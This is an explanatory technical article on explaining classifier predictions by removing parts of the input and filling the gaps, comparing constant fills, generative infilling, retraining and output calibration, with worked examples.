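# Generated infill in place of masked image regions and text tokens when explaining a model's predictions

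## Explaining a prediction by removing part of the input

Infilling is a technique for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions. Researchers remove part of an input, such as a region of a photograph or a word in a sentence, have a generative model fill the gap with plausible content, and record how the prediction changes. Infilling belongs to a family of explanation methods that simulate removing part of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 of these methods and related the family to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing a case where some factor is present with a case where only that factor is absent. The methods differ in how they remove a part (the step infilling concerns), which output they track, and how they turn the changes into a score for each part.

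Most work on infilling deals with classifiers, which take an input and return a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet photographs, or "positive" and "negative" for a movie review. An *attribution* is a number that measures how much one part of an input contributed to the model's output. A *saliency map* shows the attributions for an image as a heatmap over its pixels or regions. A *rationale* is the set of words in a text that a method or a person marks as important to the output. Such explanations can reveal that a model is right for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to religion. "Posting"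 occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example in which the removal itself causes a problem. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, assigns a photograph of a freight car to the class "freight car" with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a gray square lowers the probability to 0.391. Graying out the background instead, with the car left visible, lowers it to 0.003, close to the 0.001 expected from a random guess among 1,000 classes.

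The covered part of the car seems to have contributed 0.441 and the background 0.829, which would mean the background mattered almost twice as much. This could be correct, since a classifier may well learn that freight cars stand on rails and use the rails as a cue. But graying out the background removes the scenery and also gives a model trained on ordinary photographs an image of an object among flat gray shapes. The drop to 0.003 combines these two effects, as does the drop to 0.391, where the gray patch was smaller, and we can't tell from either number how much each effect contributed. Inputs of this kind are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they are unlikely under the distribution the model's training data came from.

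Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, ask which parts of an image would most change the classifier's decision if it had not seen them. Covering a part with a gray patch does not quite test this, because the gray is also input to the classifier. In slides under the same title, Chang and colleagues give a medical example in which part of an image suggests cancer because of its color. The useful comparison is with the same part in its usual color, since a gray rectangle does not look like healthy tissue.

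### Leave-one-out and the constant fills

The simplest procedure, *leave-one-out*, removes one part at a time and records the change in output. If f(x) is the probability of the class of interest for input x, the attribution of part i is

a(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

A positive attribution counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across photographs and monitored the classifier's output to find out whether the model located the object or relied on the surrounding context. Agarwal and Nguyen's version moves a 29 × 29 pixel square across a 224 × 224 pixel image in steps of three pixels. Each explanation requires 4,356 altered copies of the image, one for each of the 66 × 66 positions. They then enlarge the resulting grid of attributions to the size of the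 image.

The words "without i" hide a decision. A sentence can close up around a missing word, but an image cannot lose a square of pixels and stay an image. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore write each altered image as a mixture:

altered image = x · (1 − m) + filler · m

Here m is a mask equal to 1 inside the removed region and 0 elsewhere, and the filler is a second image of the same size. The filler can change while the classifier, masks and scoring stay fixed, in which case any difference between the resulting saliency maps comes from the filler.

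A *constant fill* is a fill chosen without using a learned model of what images or sentences look like. For images, the usual choices are gray, random noise, and a blurred copy of the original. The gray is normally the average color of the training images, which standard preprocessing turns into zeros. Blur removes fine detail but keeps coarse colors and shapes, so it varies with the picture and is only loosely "constant".

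For text, the simplest option is to delete the word, which shortens the sentence. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compares deletion with two replacements. One is the padding token, which normally brings short texts up to a common length and which the paper uses as the equivalent of setting the word's numerical representation to zero. The other is the token that stands for an unknown word. It is also possible to replace the word with the mask token, the blank that some language models learn to fill, and leave it unfilled. None of these options is neutral. For example, a movie review quoted in the paper contains the words "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". Deleting "stepping" leaves "it is a good stone for director Sprecher", which is grammatical but means something else.

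Many papers measure the change in *log-odds* instead of probability. The log-odds of a probability p is log2(p/(1 − p)). It equals 0 when p is 0.5, and each unit increase doubles the odds in favor of the class. The same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 is a drop of about 1.0 unit, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.50 is a drop of only about 0.06. The gray square lowers the freight car's log-odds by 2.9 units and the gray background lowers it by 10.7, a much wider gap than in probabilities. Pham and colleagues use base 2, while Chang and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm. Natural logarithms would multiply every value by about 0.69 and leave the ranking of the parts unchanged.

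### Removing many parts at once

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior around one input. It first divides the input into units that people can recognize, which are words in a text and *superpixels* (contiguous patches of similar pixels) in an image. It then makes many copies of the input, each keeping a random number of randomly chosen units. It grays out the other superpixels in an image and deletes the other words from a text. The classifier scores every copy, and LIME fits a weighted sum of the units to these scores, counting each unit as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Copies that resemble the original have more influence on the fit. The fitted weights are the attributions, and LIME caps how many can be nonzero to keep the explanation short.

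Removing random combinations of words or image regions, as LIME does, can reveal effects that leave-one-out misses. If either of two words is enough to determine the prediction, deleting only one of them changes nothing, but some of LIME's copies lack both. LIME also damages the input more than leave-one-out does. Pham and colleagues point out that an average LIME copy of a text has lost half its words and often contains large grammatical errors. LIME also tests only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Agarwal and Nguyen run it with 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, out of roughly 10^15 possible combinations.

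### Models that fill the gap

An *inpainter* takes an image and a mask that marks a missing region, and fills that region with new content consistent with the rest of the image. It learns to do this from photographs with artificial holes, where the original shows what belonged there. Agarwal and Nguyen use an inpainter named DeepFill-v1, which takes a color image and a mask, both 256 × 256 pixels. They pair each classifier with a version of DeepFill-v1 trained on the same photograph collection. DeepFill-v1 is a generative adversarial network, meaning that it trained against a second network that learned to tell completed images from real ones. Chang and colleagues also try a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a short code and decodes that code into a full image. DeepFill-v1 produces one completion for a given image and mask, although many others could be plausible.

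A *masked language model* fills in missing text and gives a probability for each candidate. BERT, the most common one in this literature, learned by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Given a sentence with a blank, it assigns a probability to each of the 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. In the movie review from Pham and colleagues, BERT's candidates for the place of "stepping" include "stepping" at 0.9793, "rolling" at 0.0050 and "casting" at 0.0021. The probability is more spread out for the preposition after "stone", with 0.8712 for "for" and 0.0860 for "to". An explanation method can insert the most likely candidate, or it can use *marginalization*, which averages the classifier's output over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

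### Tests of an attribution

Attributions can't be checked against known correct answers. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, most of which also remove part of the input and need something to replace it.

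Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the *deletion metric* for saliency maps. They remove pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution, plot the probability of the predicted class, and use the area under the curve as the score. A lower score is better because the probability should drop early if the map ranks the most important pixels first. They set the removed pixels to a constant value instead of blurring them because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. Their *insertion metric* starts with a blurred image and restores pixels until the image is complete, and a higher score is better. They don't start with a plain image because it can create false evidence, such as an oval region that may look like a balloon against the flat background. For text, Pham and colleagues compute the deletion metric by deleting one token at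 a time until 20% of the tokens are gone.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, uses two related measures for rationales. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed from the text. *Sufficiency* is the fall when only the rationale remains. Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 for a full review, 0.30 for the review without the rationale, and 0.85 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05. Both scores are good, since low sufficiency means that the rationale alone is almost enough to produce the original probability. When a method gives each word an importance score, *ERASER* treats the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and averages the results.

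All these measures run the original classifier on damaged inputs, so they have the same ambiguity as the freight car example. Hooker and colleagues propose ROAR (remove and retrain) as a remedy. They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each with the average color, train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They train five times for each fraction because accuracy varies a little from run to run. The new classifier is trained on images that contain the replacement color, so a large loss of accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried real information. The drawback is that ROAR tests a different classifier from the one whose predictions the attributions explain. Accuracy can also stay high when other pixels duplicate the missing information, even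 if the original model relied on the removed ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the procedure also favors blurry maps.

Another approach compares attributions with human annotations. For images, researchers derive a box from the saliency map and measure its overlap with the box that annotators drew around the object, or, in the *pointing game*, check whether the map's highest point lies inside the annotators' box. For text, they compare the rationale with the words that annotators highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish *plausible* rationales, which people find agreeable, from *faithful* ones, which the model relied on. Agreement with annotators measures only plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road. A map that highlights the road would be accurate but would score lower on box overlap. The newsgroup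 explanation based on "Posting" would score poorly against human annotations for the same reason.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test whether an attribution depends on the model. They replace the classifier's learned weights with random ones, recompute the saliency map, and compare it with the original by rank correlation and measures of visual similarity. They randomize the whole network, then layer after layer from the output downward, then single layers with the rest intact. If the map hardly changes, it cannot describe what the model learned. Pham and colleagues adapt the test to text by randomizing only the classification layer and recording how much each word's attribution changes in sign and size. A map that does change passes only a weak test, because it can depend on the weights without representing them correctly. *Revisiting Sanity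 Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that the outcome also depends on the data distribution.

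## What "in-distribution" means and why an explanation might need it

Researchers use infilling to keep altered inputs "realistic" or "in-distribution". These words can refer to three different properties: the input looks plausible to a person, it is likely under the distribution that produced the training data, or the classifier processes it as it does its training inputs, with similar accuracy and equally trustworthy probabilities. An input can have one of these properties without the others.

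Some text looks wrong to people but is normal for a classifier. SST-2, a set of about 70,000 movie-review texts labeled positive or negative, includes phrases cut out of sentences as well as whole sentences. A reader would assume that "good stepping stone for" had lost its ending, but a classifier trained on SST-2 has learned from many such fragments. Conversely, a photograph of a freight car under floodlights at night would look plausible to a person, but a collection of daytime photographs would contain almost none like it. Some classifiers also work well on inputs that are neither plausible to people nor likely in the training data. One type of image classifier, described below, often makes the same prediction when large parts of a photograph are missing, although it was never trained on such images.

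Tests of whether altered inputs are in-distribution can measure different properties. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares altered sequences with real ones. One of its methods, kernel density estimation, fits a smooth probability density to the real data, which shows whether the altered sequences fall where the density is low. This measures likelihood under the data without using the classifier. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, instead use the classifier's accuracy on altered texts as a proxy.

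Whether an input is in-distribution also depends on which training data we count. Mask tokens appeared constantly in BERT's original training. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a specific task, with texts that contain no mask tokens. Hase and colleagues count only the fine-tuning data, so they consider masked sentences out-of-distribution.

### The usual argument

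The freight car example already contains the usual argument against constant fills, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Constant fills produce inputs unlike the training data.
2. A classifier's outputs on such inputs are unreliable.
3. The drop in output after a constant fill therefore mixes the effect of the lost information with the effect of the strange input.

Supporters of infilling add that a plausible fill removes the strangeness and leaves only the effect of the lost information.

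The first premise is true of most photographs, but it depends on the data and the fill. Some brain scans already contain black patches, so blacking one out changes nothing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, tests several fills on scans whose intensities are in standard deviations from the mean. Its "black" and "white" are −10 and +10, both outside the range observed in the test set. A third fill uses the lowest intensity in each image, which at least occurs in the scan.

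For the second premise, *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) states that there is no expectation about what a model will return on out-of-distribution inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls the model's behavior on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation". Training only constrains a model's outputs near the training data, so its outputs elsewhere may or may not be sensible. Researchers have to test whether a particular classifier goes wrong on a particular fill.

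Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, ran such a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a *convolutional* network, which slides small filters across the image. When they blacked out a random half of each photograph, the predictions concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, so lost information is an unlikely cause. With a quarter of the image masked, most of the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. The researchers call this effect *missingness bias*.

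The average color of the dataset, a random color for each image and a random color for each pixel all gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly recognize what was in a completely blurred photograph, so blur is less strange partly because it removes less information.

Missingness bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same ResNet with eight different fill colors and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colors. The explanations agreed little more than random ones would. They then removed the top-ranked patches, which changed the prediction no more often than removing patches ranked by an explanation of a different network or at random.

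Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, put the mixture into a formula. A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are correct. Let S be the set of parts left intact. The predictive power of S is the fall in the classifier's average loss when S is intact, compared with altering every part. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Decker and colleagues prove that

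predictive power of S = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias is the gap between the true class frequencies and the classifier's output when every part is altered. If a classifier assigns probability 0.9 to "jigsaw puzzle" for an entirely gray image, this bias is large, and any set of parts looks more useful than it is. The information term is how much information the classifier's output gives about the true label when only the parts in S are intact. The calibration error is how far the classifier's probabilities are off on those same inputs. If the classifier is calibrated on every altered input, only the information term remains.

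This formula concerns averages over a whole dataset. The paper's theorem about explanations of single predictions is much weaker. It bounds the mean squared error of the attributions by twice the largest calibration error plus a term that depends only on the chosen confidence level, and is about 4.9 at 95% confidence. Two attributions between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, or 4 when squared, so this bound doesn't rule out any error, and the case for single predictions has to rest on experiments.

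### A strange input still gets a real response

Hase and colleagues agree that out-of-distribution inputs are a problem but think the usual argument fails to show why. When a particular trained model's confidence drops after someone replaces part of its input, they write, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. The model might have responded differently if its training data had included inputs of this kind, but it would then have been a different model from the one being explained.

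The objection is strong when the altered input is itself of interest. An engineer who wants to know what a classifier will do when dirt covers part of a camera lens can find out by covering part of the image with a dark patch. The objection is weaker when someone uses the drop in the classifier's score to infer how much evidence the covered part provided, which is how people usually read an attribution.

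Hase and colleagues base their own argument on this difference between what people expect an explanation to convey and what it does convey. They call it *social misalignment*, a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg. According to Hase and colleagues, people expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat a part of the input as evidence. The attribution should therefore depend on the training data, not on the network's random initial weights or the designer's choice of settings. On inputs unlike anything in the training data, the model has learned nothing relevant, so the initial weights and settings have more influence.

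Their example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its prediction for a word, we replace the word with the mask token. Since the word was the whole input, we always compare the prediction with the same number, the classifier's output for a lone mask token. The dictionary doesn't contain that token, so the classifier could not have learned from the data what to output for it.

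Suppose two classifiers, trained on this dictionary from different random starting weights, agree about every word in it. Both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "table" 0.50. For the lone mask token, the first outputs 0.30 and the second 0.70. The attribution of "wonderful" is then 0.65 for the first classifier and 0.25 for the second. "Table" gets 0.20 from the first and −0.20 from the second, so it counts as positive evidence in one explanation and negative evidence in the other. Both classifiers still rank the words in the same order, because each subtracts its own mask output from every word's probability. In longer texts, the accidental part of the attribution can differ from word to word, so the rankings can differ too.

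The argument depends on a claim about what people expect, which Hase and colleagues base on the standard description of attributions rather than a survey. They also note that random starting weights affect a network's outputs on ordinary inputs, so the difference is one of degree. The argument isn't specific to infilling, since any method that gives the classifier relevant training for the altered inputs would also address the problem.

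### Five ways to remove words

Hase and colleagues tested how far different replacements disturb a text classifier. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on SST-2 and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They compared five methods:

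- replacing each token with the mask token
- setting the *attention mask* to zero for the removed tokens, so that the rest of the network draws no information from them
- cutting the tokens out and closing the gap
- replacing each token's numerical representation with zeros
- marginalization, with ten samples from a masked language model

The mask token and the attention mask did best. For BERT, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. For RoBERTa, it did so by up to 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2. For BERT on SST-2, zeros were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. Marginalization, the only method of the five that produces natural text, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

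Majority voting could account for much of the gap that seems to count against infilling. For every method except marginalization, the researchers made ten copies of each text with different random tokens removed and took the majority prediction. Marginalization was so slow that they used only one copy of each text. With 80% of the tokens removed, any given token survives in at least one of ten copies about 89% of the time, compared with 20% for a single copy.

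Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how strange a filled-in input is. When most of a sentence is missing, a language model can write a natural sentence with a different meaning, and a classifier that reads it correctly will be marked wrong because its prediction doesn't match the original label. A fill that leaks the removed content, as blur does, can keep accuracy high even when the input is strange.

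Hase and colleagues address this with *Counterfactual Training*. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. The label may no longer fit the remaining text, but a good model should learn to make a calibrated guess from it. This training improved accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the replacement methods. They left out marginalization because it requires too much computation.

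Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Changes ranged from a gain of 0.06 points on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to a loss of 1.46 points on Evidence Inference, a dataset about medical trials. These figures come from the best of ten models for each dataset, and the difference on each dataset is within the margin of error.

Counterfactual Training also changed the scores of explanations. Hase and colleagues searched for good rationales by trying up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeping the best one. On SNLI, sufficiency was −1.54 points for the ordinary models, meaning that they were slightly more confident when given only the selected words than when given the whole text. After Counterfactual Training it was 15.38. Comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 55.78 to 31.62. Both changes are for the worse, but the researchers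 believe the original scores were too good. A search can more easily find words that push the confidence to an extreme when the classifier behaves erratically on damaged text.

### The effect of deleting one word

Pham and colleagues doubt that the problem is serious when an explanation removes only one word. They measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose from such a removal on SST, on e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with human explanations) and on MultiRC, where the classifier judges answers to questions about a passage. Inputs average about 20, 24 and 299 tokens, respectively.

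| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact text | 87.83% | 90.92% | 69.10% |
| Loss with one token deleted (points) | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| Loss with one token replaced by BERT (points) | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Loss with LIME's deletions (points) | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Deleting one token lowers the score by 1 to 5 points, and part of this drop must come from lost information. Replacing the token with BERT's prediction instead recovers 1.32 points on SST, 0.06 on e-SNLI and 0.86 on MultiRC. These gains would equal the drop caused by the input's strangeness if the replacements removed all the strangeness and restored none of the information. But BERT often puts the original word back, which restores information too, so the drop caused by strangeness may be even smaller.

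SST classifiers may tolerate deletion partly because many of their training examples are fragments. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when a predicted label flips, while an attribution uses the full change in probability. A deletion could lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.80 purely because it made the sentence ungrammatical, and accuracy would stay the same.

LIME's deletions lower accuracy to 71% on SST, 65% on e-SNLI and 51% on MultiRC, which is close to chance because MultiRC has only two labels. These losses still reflect both missing information and broken grammar, and a person would also struggle to judge a review from half its words. But the strangeness of the text could matter far more here, and LIME is where Pham and colleagues find some benefit from BERT replacements.

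### Classifiers that accept gaps

The alternative to infilling is to change the classifier so that it can work with missing parts. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches of each training image blacked out. The retrained network kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, and LIME's explanation of it now beat the random ranking in the removal test.

Retraining took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. As with ROAR, retraining produces a different classifier, so the method suits developers willing to deploy the retrained version. Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training has the same limitation.

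*Vision transformers* can process an image with parts left out, without retraining. A vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches and turns each into a token that records its content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop those of the removed patches and run the network on the rest. They used ViT-S, which is similar in size to ResNet-50. Its prediction stayed the same in many cases where ResNet-50's changed, and when it did change, the new prediction was usually related to the old one. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "cliff dwelling" and ViT-S predicted "sea slug".

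They also removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects the networks still recognized. ViT-S was again more consistent than the ResNet.

Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, since ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when both received blacked-out patches. Dropping the tokens improved ViT-S further. But blacked-out patches can still mislead a transformer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumor in a scan. After they black out patches unrelated to the tumor, it predicts "healthy", although the tumor is still visible.

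*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* includes *attention masking* among its tests on breast MRI. This method blocks the selected patches inside the transformer so they do not affect the output. Like token dropping, it leaves no gap to fill. Both methods require access to the network's internals, and neither works for a convolutional network, which needs a complete image.

### A separate evaluator

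Jethani and colleagues leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second one, EVAL-X, to judge explanations. During training, each feature of each input has a 50% chance of being hidden, so masked inputs are in-distribution for EVAL-X, and it learns to estimate the probability of each label from any subset of the features.

EVAL-X is designed to detect explanations that reveal the predicted class through which features they select. Some explanation methods train two networks together, a selector that picks the important features and a predictor that classifies the input from those features alone. L2X, one of these methods, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits with a single pixel per image. One pixel reveals almost nothing about a digit, but its position can encode the class. The selector recognizes a 3 and picks a pixel in a place that stands for "3", and the predictor learns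 what each place means. Retraining on the selected pixels, as ROAR does, could teach the new classifier the same code. EVAL-X avoids this by training on random masks, which carry no information about the digit.

The same experiment points to a risk for any classifier trained on masked inputs. If the shape of a mask depends on what it covers, the shape can be evidence for the label. Training with random masks prevents the classifier from learning that connection. Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X is a different model from the one that makes the predictions. It can show whether the selected features are informative about the label, but the original classifier may have used other features.

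### Correcting the outputs

Two recent methods leave the classifier's weights unchanged and adjust its outputs on altered inputs. One of them, ReCalX, divides the classifier's raw class scores by a number called a temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. ReCalX learns separate temperatures for lightly and heavily altered inputs, and for each dataset it needs only 200 validation examples, with ten altered copies per level of alteration. Decker and colleagues report better calibration and more stable explanations on ImageNet and several tabular datasets.

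Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes. This is deliberate, because ReCalX aims to preserve the model's predictions, but it limits which errors ReCalX can correct. If a half-black photograph of a flatworm makes the classifier predict "crossword puzzle", ReCalX can only lower the confidence of that prediction.

Sridhar and colleagues' MCal can change which class the model predicts. It replaces the vector of raw class scores z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are learned. They are trained so that the corrected scores for an altered input predict the class that the original classifier chose for the intact one. A two-class problem requires only six learned numbers, and any local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of removed features. On medical images, text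 and tables, they report that MCal is competitive with remedies that need more computation, including retraining, and sometimes better. They conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the outputs rather than a deep flaw in what the network has learned.

If they are right, a correction that needs little computation could replace an inpainter in many cases. But their measure of missingness bias compares only the overall class frequencies before and after removal, so a classifier that wrongly changed ten scans from "tumor" to "healthy" and ten others from "healthy" to "tumor" would get a perfect score of zero. They therefore also test the quality of LIME explanations, and on brain scans the corrected classifier gives better sufficiency scores. Because the correction depends only on the class scores and the fraction removed, it also makes the same adjustment for a harmless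 gap as for an equally large one that happens to form a crossword pattern, unless the class scores differ.

ReCalX and MCal also change what is being explained, because the attributions describe the classifier together with its correction. Infilling keeps the original classifier and its outputs, and it works even when a company offers access only through an online service. It also tests how the classifier responds to a complete input with something else in place of the missing part, whereas a classifier that accepts gaps has to predict without that part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends generative fills as the principled way to avoid unnatural inputs, though they require "an additional model whose own validity must be verified".

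## The quantity that infilling estimates

Many different contents could fill a gap, and the classifier's output depends on which one does, so infilling methods usually aim at an average. Let x be the input, r the removed region, x_r the content of that region, and x∖r everything else. The classifier's expected output for class c when region r is unseen is

p(c|x∖r) = E[ p(c|x∖r, x_r) ], where x_r follows p(x_r|x∖r)

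Here p(x_r|x∖r) is the *conditional distribution*, the probability of each possible content of the region given the rest of the input. The formula is the marginalization described earlier, written to cover images as well as text. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) takes the idea from Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who proposed it in 2008 as one of three ways to find a classifier's prediction when a feature is unknown. The other two are to mark the feature as unknown, which few classifiers allow, and to retrain the classifier without it, which is infeasible to repeat for every region of an image.

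The formula combines the classifier with a description of what images or sentences normally look like. Nobody has the true conditional distribution of photographs or English sentences, so a generator supplies its own distribution, p_G. Chang and colleagues first write down the target above and then make this substitution:

E[ p(c|x∖r, x_r) ], where x_r follows p_G(x_r|x∖r)

The result now depends on the generator as well as the classifier, and it can differ from the target wherever p_G differs from p.

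We can read the average p(c|x∖r) as a forecast of the classifier's output by someone who knows how the classifier responds to every complete input but sees only x∖r. It is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. The attribution measures how far the real output lies from this forecast. It compares the region's actual content with what usually appears in such a place, so content that the surroundings already predict tends to receive a small attribution.

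### An example with four words

The numbers in this example are invented. A sentiment classifier gives "the film was great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. We mask the last word, and a masked language model proposes four candidates.

| Candidate | Generator's probability | Classifier's output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.465 |
| great | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
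| dull | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The products add up to 0.765, which is the classifier's expected output when the last word is unseen. In log-odds, the output falls from 4.25 to 1.70, so the attribution of "great" is about 2.55. Other ways of removing the word give very different results. Replacing it with the padding token, for example, gives an output of 0.55.

| Way of removing "great" | Output without the word | Attribution in log-odds |
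|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.765 | 2.55 |
| Insert only the most likely word, "good" | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Insert the padding token | 0.55 | 3.96 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.84 | 1.85 |

Inserting only "good" measures how much more positively the classifier scores "great" than "good". This comparison is legitimate but narrow, because it ignores the one-in-five chance of a negative word. A single likely fill is a good substitute for the average only if the classifier responds similarly to all the likely fills.

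Replacing "great" with a padding token works only if the classifier responds sensibly to padding, and its output of 0.55 could be an accident of training, like the outputs for a lone mask token in the sentiment-dictionary example. Even if the response is sensible, padding compares the output for "great" with a nearly neutral one, while the average over infills compares it with 0.765, which is well above neutral because this generator gives praise a high probability after "the film was".

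The last row uses the same four completions as the first but converts each output to log-odds before averaging. Log-odds are unbounded, so they reflect how strongly each word affects the classifier's output, and the result is no longer the probability that a review with an unseen last word is positive. Averaging and converting are easy to do in the wrong order. If a method repeatedly inserts one random candidate and records the drop in log-odds, the drops are 0.52 for "good", 0 for "great", 8.50 for "bad" and 7.42 for "dull", and over many repetitions their average approaches 1.85 instead of 2.55.

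Zintgraf and colleagues average the probabilities first, as do Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, which applies the formula to text with BERT as the generator. Chang and colleagues also define their target as an average of probabilities, but the objective they optimize averages the log-odds of filled-in images.

### Prediction difference analysis

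With text, we can go through the candidates one at a time. A color patch of 10 × 10 pixels contains 300 numbers from 0 to 255, which allows about 10^722 different patches, so methods for images have to draw samples. *Prediction difference analysis* does this with a simple statistical model as its generator. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, described an early version with 20 samples for each patch, and the 2017 paper uses ten. The procedure is as follows:

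1. Choose a patch of 10 × 10 pixels.
2. Place a patch of 14 × 14 pixels around it. This adds a border two pixels wide, with 96 pixels in total.
3. Draw new content for the inner patch from a Gaussian distribution, conditional on the border.
4. Insert this content into the image and record the classifier's probability for the class of interest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten probabilities, and average them.
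6. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output, and add the difference to the total of every pixel in the inner patch.
7. Move the patch by one pixel and start again. After the last patch, divide each pixel's total by the number of inner patches that contained it.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 46,225 patch positions, and the classifier runs ten times for each, so one saliency map takes 462,250 runs. Zintgraf and colleagues report average times of 20 minutes for the image classifier AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG.

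The Gaussian describes the 588 color values of a 14 × 14 patch by their means and by their covariances, which measure how each pair of values varies together. The 2016 paper estimates them from around 25,000 patches of ImageNet photographs. Once the border values b are known, the expected content of the inner patch is

μ_in + Σ_in,b Σ_b⁻¹ (b − μ_b)

where μ_in and μ_b are the average inner and border values, Σ_b contains the covariances within the border, and Σ_in,b those between the inner patch and the border. If the border is brighter than average, the inner patch will usually be brighter too, by an amount that depends on how closely the two vary together. The samples scatter randomly around this expected content.

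Log-odds are infinite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1. To avoid this, the method replaces each p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, this turns a probability of 1 into about 0.9992 and caps the base-2 log-odds at about 10.3.

The size of the patch also matters. Zintgraf and colleagues found that replacing even a single pixel had a measurable effect on a deep network, which they had not expected. But in the single-pixel maps, it was hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it. Very large patches made the maps blurry, and 10 × 10 was a compromise.

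Attributions can be negative even for parts of the object. In a photograph that GoogLeNet correctly labels "cockatoo", the bird's face counts as evidence for the class and parts of its body count as evidence against it. The researchers suspect that those parts are evidence for "white wolf", the classifier's second-ranked class. The class probabilities add up to 1, so a patch can count against one class by supporting another.

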